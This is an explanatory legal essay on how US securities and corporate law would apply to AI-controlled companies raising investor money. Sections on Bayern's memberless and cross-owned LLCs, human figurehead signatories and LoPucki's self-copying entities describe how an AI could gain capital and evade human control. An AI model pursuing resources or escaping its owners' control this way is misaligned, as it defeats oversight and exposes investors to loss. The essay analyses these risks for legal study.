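# Securities law requirements as barriers to fundraising by AI-controlled companies

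## What must a company do before it may take investors' money?

The Securities Act of 1933, the foundation of US securities law, requires a company to register shares or other investments before selling them, unless the sale qualifies for an exemption. To register them, the company files a full disclosure document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and waits for it to take effect. An exemption allows sales without registration on stated conditions. Congress passed the Act during the Great Depression, after many buyers of shares and bonds had lost heavily to dishonest sellers. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC, which administers both statutes.

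Congress wrote the securities laws for companies run by people. AI systems now carry out long commercial tasks with little supervision, and one could come to run a company that is raising money from investors. Some of the laws' requirements assume that a human is responsible for the offer, but others require only a company, so a company controlled by an AI system could meet them.

### Securities and offers

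The U.S. Code's *Securities and Trust Indentures* defines securities to include notes, stock, bonds, options, profit-sharing certificates, fractional interests in oil wells, and anything "commonly known as a 'security'". Most fundraising involves notes or stock.

Stock is easy to classify as a security. In *Landreth Timber* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court listed the usual features of common stock: dividends that depend on profits, transferability, the ability to be pledged for a loan, votes in proportion to holdings, and the capacity to gain value. If an instrument is called stock and has these features, it is a security, and a court doesn't need to examine the deal further.

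Notes, which are written promises to repay a debt, are harder to classify because people sign them for mortgages and car loans as well as for investments. In the leading case, *Reves et al. v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that notes sold by a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas and Oklahoma were securities. Holders could cash in the notes on demand. The notes had no collateral or insurance, but they paid more interest than local banks did, and the cooperative advertised them as an "Investment Program". When it went bankrupt in 1984, more than 1,600 people held notes worth $10 million. The Court presumes that every note is a security, but an issuer can rebut the presumption by showing that its note strongly resembles an everyday note that is not a security, such as one for a home mortgage or a bank's loan for current operations. The Court judges the resemblance by four factors: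 why a reasonable buyer and seller would make the deal, how widely the seller offers the notes, what the public would reasonably take them to be, and whether something else, like collateral or insurance, already reduces the risk.

A company that borrows its working capital from a commercial bank normally sells no security, so the rules below do not apply to it, but they do apply to a company that sells IOUs to the public. Relabelling an instrument does little to avoid them. The justices in *Reves* deliberately chose a flexible test to catch people who design new instruments to escape the Act, and accepted that the status of a particular note may be unclear when it is issued. The list of securities also includes the "investment contract", which covers schemes that fit no familiar label and which courts identify by the *Howey* test.

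The definition of an offer is just as broad. It covers "every attempt or offer to dispose of" a security for value, and every solicitation of an offer to buy one. A free share given as a bonus with another purchase counts as sold. The definition depends on what a communication does and sets no condition on who or what wrote it, so a chatbot's message inviting a stranger to buy shares seems to qualify just as a broker's phone call would.

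### Register or find an exemption

Section 5 of the Act (in the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*) divides an offering into three periods. Until the company files its registration statement, it may not offer the securities to anyone. After filing but before the statement becomes effective, it may make offers but not sales, and any written offer must be a prospectus with the contents the Act prescribes. Once the statement is effective, the company may sell, and the buyer must receive the final prospectus with the security or before it.

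These prohibitions bind "any person, directly or indirectly", not just the company whose securities are on sale. A human who sets an AI system to sell unregistered shares would therefore have a hard time arguing that only the system made the sales. Section 12, which appears in the U.S. Code alongside *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets someone who bought in an unlawful unregistered sale demand the price back with interest. The buyer must sue within a year of the violation but doesn't have to prove that the seller lied.

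The alternative to registration is an exemption, and the SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024) lists the main ones. Even a sale to a single investor needs one or the other. The routes to capital are these:

- A registered public offering lets a company sell to anyone.
- A private placement, usually under the SEC's Regulation D, raises money mainly from accredited investors, whom SEC rules treat as able to buy unregistered securities because of their income, wealth or credentials.
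- Regulation Crowdfunding allows small offerings to the public through a registered online intermediary.
- Regulation A allows larger public offerings that resemble a registered one.
- Intrastate exemptions cover a company that raises money from investors in its own state.
- A token sale raises money by selling units recorded on a blockchain, which may or may not be securities.
- An offshore offering looks for its investors outside the United States.

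An exemption removes the duty to register but not the ban on fraud. *The Laws That Govern the Securities Industry*, the SEC's guide for investors, explains that the securities laws prohibit fraud of any kind in connection with the offer, purchase or sale of securities.

### Disclosure instead of approval

By Congress's design, the SEC does not approve investments, though people new to the system often assume it does. President Franklin Roosevelt told legislators in his *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities* (March 1933) that the government should do nothing that anyone could construe as approving a new security or guaranteeing its value. His *White House Statement on Securities Legislation*, issued the same day, proposed instead that issuers file true information with the government before selling, under threat of criminal penalties, and that "let the seller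 beware" replace caveat emptor.

Under current law, a registration statement generally describes the company's business and property, the security on offer and the management, and includes financial statements certified by independent accountants. SEC staff may examine it for compliance with the disclosure requirements, but investors judge for themselves whether the security is worth buying. Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it unlawful to tell a prospective buyer that an effective registration statement means the SEC has approved the security or found the statement to be true.

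Section 5 does not give any official the job of deciding whether a company run by an AI system is fit to take the public's money. If the company's registration statement disclosed that software makes every decision, the general design of the Act would leave investors to judge that for themselves. The statement has to cover who manages the company, however, and it is hard to imagine a court treating the absence of human managers as too minor to disclose.

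Liability takes the place of approval. Under section 11, buyers can sue over a registration statement that contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a required one. The possible defendants include everyone who signed it, the directors, the underwriters (the firms that distribute the securities) and the accountants who certified figures in it. Everyone except the issuer can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and that they honestly and reasonably believed the statement was true. The test of reasonableness is the care a prudent man would take in managing his own property. The issuer is liable for a material falsehood however careful it was, and it cannot avoid this by having investors sign their rights away, because section 14 makes such waivers void. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to five years in prison.

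The arrangement works to the extent that somebody fears these consequences, as deterrence theory assumes. Even when an issuer is strictly liable, investors can recover from it only what it still owns at the time of judgment. If the company has already spent their money, deterrence and compensation depend on the liability of the people around it.

### Who can be an issuer?

Section 2(a)(4) of the Act defines an issuer as "every person who issues or proposes to issue any security". Under section 2(a)(2), "person" covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, joint-stock companies, trusts, governments and "any unincorporated organization". A trust counts only where a security represents the beneficiaries' interests, so the definition includes a business trust that sells certificates but not an ordinary family trust.

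The Act's definition of "person" includes corporations but not software. An AI system therefore cannot itself be an issuer, but this barrier is weaker than it looks, because a corporation can be one and the definition sets no condition on who makes the corporation's decisions. The omission of software also affects enforcement. Section 5 prohibits conduct by a "person", and the criminal provision punishes a "person" who wilfully violates the Act, so an AI system that wrote a false prospectus would be neither the issuer nor a possible defendant. Any case would have to be brought against the company or a human instead.

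The definition of issuer makes an exception for certain investment trusts that have no board of directors. Their issuer is whoever performs the acts and assumes the duties of depositor or manager. Congress could evidently look past an entity to the party doing the work when it wanted to. But that party must again be a "person", and if software did the managing, a court would have to either attribute the work to whoever deployed the software or find that nobody fit the description. The term "unincorporated organization" raises a similar problem. It is broad enough to include a group that never filed formation papers, but the wording leaves open whether it covers an arrangement of software with no members.

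### Three different situations

Talk of "AI companies raising money" runs together situations that the law treats very differently.

In the most familiar one, humans are in charge and AI is the public face. An AI persona may answer investors' questions or front the marketing, while people decide what to offer and where the money goes. Existing law handles this reasonably well, since there are culprits of the ordinary kind. The case of the shopping app Nate is an extreme version, in which even the AI was mostly absent. As Compute Law Blog's *Securities law for AI startups* recounts, the SEC and the Justice Department alleged in April 2025 that its founder, Albert Saniger, had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI processed the app's purchases, when contract workers overseas were doing it by hand. The company had claimed an automation rate above 90 percent, and the real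 rate was essentially zero. Prosecutors had a named human to charge. (They did not yet have him in court: Saniger lived in Spain, and by mid-2025 the authorities had not completed service of the legal papers.)

The next case is a company that an AI system runs while a human signs for it. The papers show a director and perhaps a chief executive, but the AI system chooses the business, writes the disclosure and directs the spending, and the human follows its instructions. This is an AI-controlled entity, meaning a legal person whose decisions an AI system in fact makes, whatever the papers show. Most of the difficult questions concern this kind of company, because its filing may look just like any other small company's.

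The last situation is a company with no human owner, officer, or hired signatory. It would face the most obstacles, because any requirement that only a human can meet would stop it.

The latter two can involve AI-fronted fundraising, in which an AI system runs the offer and decides how to use the proceeds. The term excludes fundraising run by humans who use a chatbot as their spokesman, even if investors cannot tell the difference.

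### Why an AI system would want investors

Money buys computing power, labour and legal services, which are useful for almost any goal, including goals an AI's developers never intended. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the instructions that developers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. Nobody can specify everything, so even a system that reliably optimises may pursue something other than what its designers had in mind. Hadfield and Koh call this the alignment problem, and a system with this problem is misaligned.

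Hadfield and Koh also cite a challenge from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman to give an agent $100,000 and have it make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Somebody else provides the starting money, and an agent that managed the same tenfold return on $1,000 would finish with only $10,000. With outside capital, a business isn't limited by how much money it starts with. Investors can fund it before it has earned anything, the amount depends on what they believe, and a company that sells shares doesn't have to repay the money on a fixed date. An AI system might also get money by working, trading or stealing, but selling securities stands out because it could bring in a large sum quickly from people who hand it over willingly.

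### Four questions for every rule

Whether a given requirement would stand in the way depends on what exactly it demands. Four questions separate the possibilities:

1. Does the rule require a legal person, meaning anything the law lets own property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit?
2. Does it require a natural person, that is, a human being?
3. Does it require a human whose identity somebody checks?
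4. Does it require a human whom the law can punish?

The last three questions are separate, because requiring a human signature does not ensure that an identifiable person will suffer if the document is false. Suppose an AI system runs a corporation and writes its registration statement, which contains a serious falsehood. The corporation's only officer and director is a man who collects a monthly fee, and he signs the statement without reading it.

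The corporation is a legal person, so it can be the issuer. Section 6(a) of the Act requires the signatures of the issuer, its principal executive, financial and accounting officers, and a majority of its board. The man supplies them all, and because he is human, he satisfies any rule that requires a human signatory. Section 6(a) does not require a check of his identity, so any verification has to come from elsewhere in the process. Each signature is presumed to have the authority of the person whose name it bears, and the burden of proof is on whoever denies it.

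Section 11 exposes the figurehead to a civil suit even if he did not read the registration statement, because his defence would depend on a reasonable investigation that he never made. He could owe investors far more than he earned from the arrangement, though they could collect only what he has. A criminal conviction requires wilfulness, which is harder to show against a man who did not know about the falsehood. The AI system that inserted the falsehood cannot be charged because it is not a legal "person".

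## Can an AI control a company that issues securities?

Securities law mostly leaves the question of who runs a company to the law under which the company was formed. In the United States that is state law, and the answer varies with the type of company. In the simplest arrangement, which existing law already allows, humans own a company and let an AI agent (software that acts on its own to reach a goal) make its decisions. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An agent called Luna manages the shop's stock, sets prices and hires staff. Human owners who delegate this much can normally take the power back. It is harder to say whether a company can exist in which no human has that power.

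### The company with no members

Most of the debate concerns the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts. The members set the internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement, and state statutes give them great freedom over its contents. The law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that this freedom allows software to run an LLC that has no owner at all. The method, as Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, later set it out, has four steps:

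1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the system's hardware and any intellectual property rights in it.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

Under this scheme, the LLC is the legal person, not the software, and the operating agreement gives the software's output legal effect within the LLC. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that some business owners are already paid under formulas that software runs and no human follows in detail. The result is enforceable if the operating agreement adopts the formula.

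The dispute is mainly about the last step, because an LLC without members normally has to close. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern's argument depends on this being a default rule. The model statute lists the rules an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day limit is not among them, so a founder could remove the limit before leaving. New York's statute is more explicit, allowing an LLC to go without members for 180 days or any other period the operating agreement provides.

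### Would the courts accept it?

Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, doubts that they would. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", and Scherer reads this to mean that an LLC stops being one when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that the definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the same statute provides for periods without members. Virginia's statute and the model statute even let people form an LLC before it has any members, so that it is ready when somebody needs it. Legislators clearly contemplated memberless companies, but a shell company intended for a future owner is very different from a business that will never have one, as Bayern concedes.

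Scherer also expects judges to reject the result as absurd. Bayern's answer is largely practical. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that a robot controls the owner. It is hard to see what they could sue for, or why the seller should get the house back and also keep the price. A ruling that the LLC had dissolved would not end the company immediately, because dissolution starts a winding-up period that can last for years, during which non-members can act for the company.

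These replies are less convincing for a company that sells securities. The seller of the house received the agreed price and lost nothing, whereas buyers in an unlawful unregistered sale could sue under section 12 of the Securities Act without showing that anything was wrong with the LLC's structure. Bayern also relies on the fact that operating agreements are private and counterparties seldom learn how an LLC governs itself, but a company that registers an offering must describe its management publicly. An LLC in winding up still exists, but it does so to settle its affairs, which is a poor basis for raising new capital.

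### Companies that own each other

Bayern's second method is for states that require LLCs to have members. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that leaves decisions to software. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each LLC still has a member, so the 90-day limit never starts, but neither has a human member.

An LLC can also keep its human members but leave them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, scattered and mostly unknown to one another, whose operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision or any change to the agreement. A company that sold LLC interests to the public would ordinarily acquire a similar membership. If its operating agreement put the software in charge and set a high enough threshold for amendments, the investors would own the company without being able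 to redirect it. A single human owner threatens the software's control much more, because a sole member can by default rewrite the agreement at any time.

The founder needs only one state to allow an AI to control an LLC. American courts generally apply the law of the state of formation to a company's internal affairs, so an LLC that is valid in the state where its founder formed it can do business in other states.

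### Can a ban keep up?

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) accepts Bayern's reasoning and extends it beyond LLCs, arguing that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of a large majority of entity types in most countries, including American partnerships and corporations. LoPucki and Bayern disagree about whether this matters. Bayern favoured experimentation, arguing that an algorithm with one willing human collaborator can already do nearly everything that a memberless company would allow. LoPucki replies that collaborators have scruples, can go to prison and are hard to duplicate. LoPucki also thinks that an algorithm with a company is far more dangerous than one without, because the company gives it an identity it can use to open bank accounts, accumulate wealth and use that wealth in the capital markets.

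A company could respond to a state's ban on AI control by moving to another jurisdiction. According to LoPucki, an entity can change its legal home, or convert into another type of entity, without relocating its operations. It can also form new companies and copy its software into them. Some jurisdictions form a company within an hour, and some charge as little as $70. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of adopting a ban. An entity that had copied itself into all ten would, on average, survive in one. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction would not adopt the ban would be about 65 percent. That chance would be lower if legislatures copied one another.

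An AI-controlled company that issues securities benefits less from being able to move than one that only trades online. Reincorporating in another state changes the rules on members and managers, but section 5 of the Securities Act applies wherever the company is chartered. Investors also keep their claims against a company that has raised money from them, even if its software is copied into a new company.

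### Corporations and human directors

The drafters of the model LLC statute noted that LLCs matter most outside the public capital markets. A company that wants to sell stock will usually be a corporation, and corporate law is less accommodating to AI control. Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. In the United Kingdom, the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Bayern concluded from rules like Delaware's that nobody could create a fully autonomous corporation.

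LoPucki disagrees. Section 141(a) of the same Delaware law requires a board to manage a corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's certificate of incorporation. To test the exception, LoPucki filed a certificate for BA 230 Corporation stating that it would have no board and would be managed by an LLC. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. A rule about who may be a director would not affect a corporation that has no directors. Several scholars read section 141(a) the same way, but a filing office's acceptance of a certificate does not settle how a court would treat it, especially in a suit brought by shareholders.

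Some legal systems approach the matter through liability. Germany's statute on limited liability companies, which LoPucki quotes, covers shareholders who let someone ineligible to be a director run the business. If they do so deliberately or through gross negligence, they must compensate the company for damage caused by that person's breaches of duty. The German rule gives the owners a reason to care who is really in charge. A bare requirement that directors be human does not reach that far, because a human director who carries out an AI system's instructions still fills the seat. (How easily outsiders can detect a nominee director is a question about ownership records.)

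Cross-ownership also works less well for corporations than for LLCs. In Delaware, a corporation cannot vote the shares it owns in another corporation if that other corporation holds a majority of its votes. If two AI-run corporations owned most of each other and sold the remaining voting shares to the public, the public investors would hold all the votes that counted and could elect a new board. LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

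### What would investors be buying?

If an LLC without members sells memberships, the buyers become members and could dismiss the software unless the operating agreement prevents it. The LLC could instead sell notes, since lenders do not become members. It might also sell interests that carry a share of the profits but no vote. Bayern describes a memberless company whose beneficiaries are shareholders only in the economic sense, and North Carolina's LLC statute distinguishes members from those who own only an economic interest. Neither choice would avoid securities law. The *Reves* presumption would cover the notes, and a passive profit share sold to the public looks much like an investment contract.

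Common stock usually carries votes, so an AI system trying to raise money from investors and keep lasting control would do better with notes, non-voting interests or a founder's block of shares large enough to outvote everyone else. Such a block needs a holder, and a human holder can stop voting in the AI system's favor.

A company's legal form also affects how it can raise capital. A conventional corporation has a board and officers who can sign a registration statement under section 6(a), but a pair of LLCs that own each other has nobody who obviously fits those roles. The structures that best exclude humans from control are therefore the least suited to a registered public offering, so their organizers would have more reason to seek an exemption from registration.

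### Manfred and the tax number

In May 2026 the firm ClawBank said that its AI agent, Manfred, had formed a company and obtained a tax number for it. Accounts conflict on whether a human signed the papers. The US Internal Revenue Service requires every applicant except government bodies to name a "responsible party" who controls or manages the entity, and this must be an individual, not another company. Manfred may well have filled in and sent the forms, but a compliant application would have named a human. The announcement is therefore better evidence that software can complete the paperwork than that it can form a company with no human on record.

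Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has made a similar distinction. Government Technology reported her view that AI agents could be used to raise money or buy companies but probably not to start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's corporate rules. If she is right, the requirements for forming a company are a greater obstacle to an AI system than those for raising money. A human founder needs to satisfy the formation requirements only once, as in Bayern's scheme.

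### Delaware's proposed AI company

Patibanda-Sanchez has since backed a legal form designed for AI management, the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, proposed a supervised trial in which AI agents would manage these companies. They argue that a prohibition would fail and push autonomous businesses offshore, whereas injured parties could sue a recognised company. Neither author is neutral. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership that is developing the framework, and Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its budget, from companies with their legal home there. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission in June that a new type of entity would be a "huge benefit" to revenues.

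The details are in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June. It would give the AI agent the position of manager but surround it with humans and conventional companies:

- Each AIC would have exactly one member, either an individual or a Delaware company. Only Delaware companies could apply to join the trial, and one AIC could not own another.
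- The member would act through a representative, who must be "a living human being".
- The member would have to put in enough cash at the start and add more whenever the AIC became undercapitalised. Creditors could enforce that duty.
- A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, or people they designate, would decide which applicants to admit. Applicants would disclose the criminal and regulatory records of their key personnel.
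- The applicant would swear that it was able to shut the agent down.

The draft also blocks Bayern's main route, because an AIC would dissolve as soon as it had no member, and its operating agreement could not change that. But the member may itself be a Delaware LLC, which the draft does not expressly require a human to control. The admissions committee could still refuse such an applicant.

The AIC would be an awkward vehicle for raising money. It could not sell shares to several investors, because it may have only one member, who may transfer only the whole interest. The parent company could sell its own shares and pass the money down, but then the parent would be the issuer and its management would matter. The AIC might be able to issue notes if borrowing fell within its stated purpose. But it could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and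 not an individual. Read literally, that would rule out selling notes to ordinary savers. Each test must also end within 24 months, so an AIC that issued a five-year note would need a plan for repaying it after leaving the trial. Delaware could excuse participants from its own rules but not from federal law, so an AIC's notes would still need registration or an exemption.

Fraud usually requires a guilty state of mind, a difficulty that Bayern set aside but one provision of the draft addresses. Under it, a court would presume that an AI agent knew whatever it could derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. A federal court hearing a securities fraud case would not have to adopt that presumption, but a legislature could use this approach to attribute knowledge and intent to a company with no human manager. The human member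 of an adequately capitalised AIC would generally not be liable for what the AIC did, unless the member used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or knew or should have known that it was acting outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection is the incentive to take part.

None of this is law. The bill would need a three-fifths majority in both houses, and Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had introduced it. A state representative who sits on the subcommittee that worked on the proposal expects the legislature to take it up in 2027. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the plan.

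### Human owners, or no AI managers at all

The "A-corp", another proposed legal form, would likewise combine AI management with human owners. Requiring human ownership would add little burden for an AI-run company raising equity, since selling shares to people would give it human owners. Their ability to restrain the company would depend on their votes and on what they knew about it.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 moved in the opposite direction from Delaware by enacting laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would prevent an AI system from being an issuer in its own name, which the federal definition of "person" already seems to rule out. They do not obviously affect Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person and the software only determines what the company does. Ohio House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further and bar AI systems from serving as a company's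 director, officer or manager. That would rule out an AIC formed under Ohio law, but it might not cover a company whose human director approves whatever the software recommends, because no AI system would hold any of those posts.

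## How long does an SEC-registered public offering take, and who examines it?

A company making its first sale of shares to the public, called an initial public offering (IPO), usually registers them on Form S-1, the SEC's standard disclosure form. The process takes roughly half a year. SEC staff, an independent auditor, outside lawyers and normally an investment bank examine the company, but only some of them need to deal with its managers in person.

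### From draft to sale

The company first drafts a registration statement. Platt (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about reforming IPOs, collected law firms' estimates of how long this takes, which range from one month to ten weeks. The company then usually submits the draft confidentially, which Congress first allowed in the JOBS Act of 2012. SEC staff read it and send a comment letter with questions and requests for changes. The company answers in writing and amends the draft, and the staff may send more comments.

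The company must make its filing public before the roadshow, the meetings where executives and bankers present the offering to large investors. After resolving the staff's comments, the company asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective. The company and its underwriters then set the price, usually within hours, and sell the shares.

Companies were waiting about 30 days for their first SEC comments in March 2026, according to *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee, 2026), which reported on a conference where SEC staff spoke. The wait had been about 70 days in November 2025, after a government shutdown during which more than 1,000 registration statements piled up.

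Several rounds of comments usually follow. Lowry, Michaely and Volkova (2016), in *Information Revelation Through Regulatory Process*, counted an average of 3.8 letters per company, while Platt estimates four to six. Estimates of the first letter's length differ more. Platt gives 40 to 60 distinct issues, but Audit Analytics' *SEC's Focus in IPO Comment Letters* (2018) found an average of 25 comments in 2016 and 20 in 2018. Part of the gap may exist because one comment can raise several issues.

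Platt estimates that staff review adds four or five months to an IPO, about twice as long as drafting takes. SpaceX's review was faster. According to the newsletter Deep Quarry (2026), the rocket company submitted its draft on 30 March 2026, went through four rounds of comments and began trading on 12 June, 74 days later.

The cost is harder to estimate. In May 2026 the SEC estimated that a company already reporting to it would gain $388,106 per filing if it could use a shorter form instead of Form S-1, partly from cheaper preparation and partly from reaching the market sooner. A first-time issuer probably spends more because it has no earlier filings to build on. Underwriters in mid-sized IPOs have also typically taken about 7 percent of the proceeds. An AI-controlled company would have to pay its lawyers and auditors for months before it received any money from the public.

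### What the SEC staff check

The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes a check on disclosure. Staff look for conflicts with SEC rules or accounting standards and for explanations that are missing or unclear. They may read the whole filing, only the financial statements, or only the disclosure on a particular issue. They do not judge the investment itself or guarantee that the disclosure is accurate. If a filing is bad enough, they put off reviewing it until the company fixes it. (Small offerings under Regulation A go through a similar process called qualification.)

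The review happens almost entirely in writing. The staff give companies phone numbers for questions, but the published procedure does not require a meeting with management or a visit to the business. An AI system could draft the registration statement and answer the comment letters. The staff would notice if the filing did not identify the company's managers, but they are much less likely to notice that the named chief executive does whatever an AI system recommends, because they mainly check the filing against the rules.

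### Effectiveness without approval

Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act, a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing unless the SEC intervenes. Companies routinely include a "delaying amendment", a standard paragraph that delays the effective date until the SEC declares the statement effective or the company removes the paragraph.

They do so largely because of the price. An SEC rule lets a company leave the price out of its prospectus at this stage only if the SEC *declares* the registration statement effective. A company that relied on the 20 days would therefore have to set its price almost three weeks before selling, and the market could move in the meantime. The SEC relaxed this restriction during the 2025 shutdown, when staff were unavailable to review filings. A company selling notes or tokens at a fixed price would have less reason to wait for the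 staff.

The SEC can stop a defective filing. Under section 8(b), it can refuse to let a registration statement take effect if the statement is incomplete or inaccurate on its face. Under section 8(d), it can issue a stop order suspending the effectiveness of a statement that contains a material falsehood or omits a required material fact. Both powers require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Section 8(e) lets the SEC investigate whether a stop order is warranted, and an issuer's failure to cooperate is a ground for issuing one.

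The SEC does not have to prove an intent to deceive to issue a stop order, and its decisions since the 1930s have treated the issuer's good faith as irrelevant. Stop orders are therefore unusually well suited to companies run by software, since the SEC can issue one without attributing knowledge or intent to the software.

### Which outsiders deal with management?

The independent auditors of the issuer's financial statements must question its managers, including about the risk of fraud, and obtain a letter in which the managers vouch for the information they provided. Auditors can also turn a client away. The audit is therefore more likely than any other examination required of every Form S-1 issuer to reveal that the nominal managers know little about the company.

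The issuer must also file a lawyer's opinion that the securities are legal. The lawyer has to establish that the company exists and has properly authorised the issue, mostly by reading its charter and resolutions. The opinion does not address whether the business is sound or who really runs it.

An underwriter would ask many more questions. Its bankers and lawyers interview executives, read contracts and often call customers so that it can prove a reasonable investigation under section 11. The executives then meet investors on the roadshow. A figurehead who signs whatever the software produces would have trouble answering weeks of unscripted questions.

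However, the Act does not require a company to hire an underwriter or list on an exchange. A company can sell its own securities on Form S-1 and leave them unlisted, but it then has to find buyers itself. Listing would involve more people, because the main US exchanges generally require independent directors and an audit committee. A direct listing lets a company join an exchange without a conventional underwritten offering, but Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026) notes that the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq still require a Securities Act registration statement.

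Currently, a company that does not list its securities on an exchange faces more government review. It must register them in each state where it sells them, even if it has registered the offering with the SEC, as the law firm Proskauer (2026) explains.

### American CryptoFed

American CryptoFed DAO LLC tried to register securities while maintaining that it had no management. It filed its founding papers in Wyoming on 1 July 2021, the day the state's law on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) took effect. A DAO is supposed to operate through software and its participants' votes instead of a conventional hierarchy, and under Wyoming's law it is a type of LLC.

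In September 2021 CryptoFed filed two forms covering the same two tokens: the Ducat, which it described as a stable currency, and the Locke, which would carry governance rights. It first filed Form 10, which registers a class of securities for continuing disclosure but does not register a sale. It filed Form S-1 a day later. The Form 10 would have taken effect automatically after 60 days, on 15 November, according to Proskauer's *SEC Halts DAO's Registration of Two Stable Tokens as Securities* (2021). The SEC began proceedings against it five days before that date.

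A second proceeding, which the SEC opened in November 2022, concerned the Form S-1. The resulting decision, the SEC's *In the Matter of the Registration Statement of American CryptoFed DAO LLC* (2023), lists what CryptoFed had left out:

- financial statements, audited or not
- a lawyer's opinion on the legality of the tokens
- the holdings of directors, executive officers and anyone with more than 5 percent
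- executive pay
- material contracts

CryptoFed replied that much of this information did not exist. It said it had no assets, liabilities or income to audit and, as a DAO, no directors or management to describe. Two of its organisers, Scott Moeller and Xiaomeng Zhou, called themselves officers only to deal with the SEC. CryptoFed had approached an auditor, who declined the work because the SEC had given too little guidance.

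The administrative law judge, Carol Fox Foelak, issued a stop order in May 2023. Foelak held that the missing financial statements and legal opinion alone justified the order, and also found the explanations for the other gaps unconvincing. There was evidence that organisers and others were being paid or would be, and that material contracts existed. The case therefore did not test what would happen if a company truly had no human managers, disclosed this, and supplied the audit and the legal opinion.

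The hearing also showed how an investigation can expose a human representative who does not understand the business. Moeller told questioners to "talk to Zhou" more than sixty times. CryptoFed had earlier refused to discuss its filings by phone and insisted on communicating in writing. Foelak considered this somewhat justified because Zhou needed time to process English and Moeller could not answer many of the questions independently. An AI-controlled company might also prefer to keep everything in writing, but the SEC can subpoena documents and testimony, as it did with CryptoFed. Foelak found that CryptoFed failed to cooperate when it refused to hand over the documents, though Moeller's testimony partly made up for it.

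The stop order never became final. CryptoFed asked to withdraw its Form S-1 in June 2022, but the SEC refused because the organisation had said it would launch its plan in July whether or not the registration was effective. In February 2026, after a broad change in US policy on crypto-assets, the SEC's *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2026) accepted both withdrawals and dismissed both cases as moot, without taking a view on the merits. CryptoFed still had no effective registration more than four years after filing.

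### The May 2026 proposal

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed a major revision of the rules for registered offerings. The comment period closed on 27 July, and the SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October. The law firm White & Case thought final rules unlikely before 2027 (*SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal*, 2026).

The main proposed change is to Form S-3, a short registration form that relies on reports the company has already filed. A company can use it to register securities in advance and sell them when conditions suit, an arrangement called a shelf. Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg (2026), in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, explain that a company must currently have reported to the SEC for a year before using the form, and that companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares face limits on its use. The proposal would remove both restrictions,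 which would let about 1,127 more companies use the form.

This would help companies that already file SEC reports and those that have just finished an IPO. A company making its first public sale on Form S-1 would still have to complete the whole process above. Registration through Form 10 would also make a company eligible for Form S-3, so a new issuer could in principle register a class of shares on Form 10 and then make its first public sale on Form S-3. This would probably save little effort, since SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has said that initial registrations on Form 10 and Form S-1 contain largely the same company disclosure and generally undergo the same staff review.

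The proposal would also bar the companies most likely to try this from using Form S-3, namely shell companies, blank-check companies and issuers of penny stock. Shell companies have little or no business of their own. Blank-check companies typically raise money to merge with a business they have yet to identify. Penny stocks are, broadly, low-priced shares that trade off the main exchanges. A company that had been in any of these categories in the previous three years would generally be ineligible too. These exclusions don't depend on who makes the company's decisions, so an AI-controlled company with a real business and an exchange listing could qualify.

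Such a company would face less scrutiny over time. After a year of reporting, most listed companies could file shelf registrations that take effect automatically. Proskauer reports that about 74 percent of reporting issuers would qualify, up from 36 percent now, and that SEC staff would be able to review fewer registration statements before sales begin.

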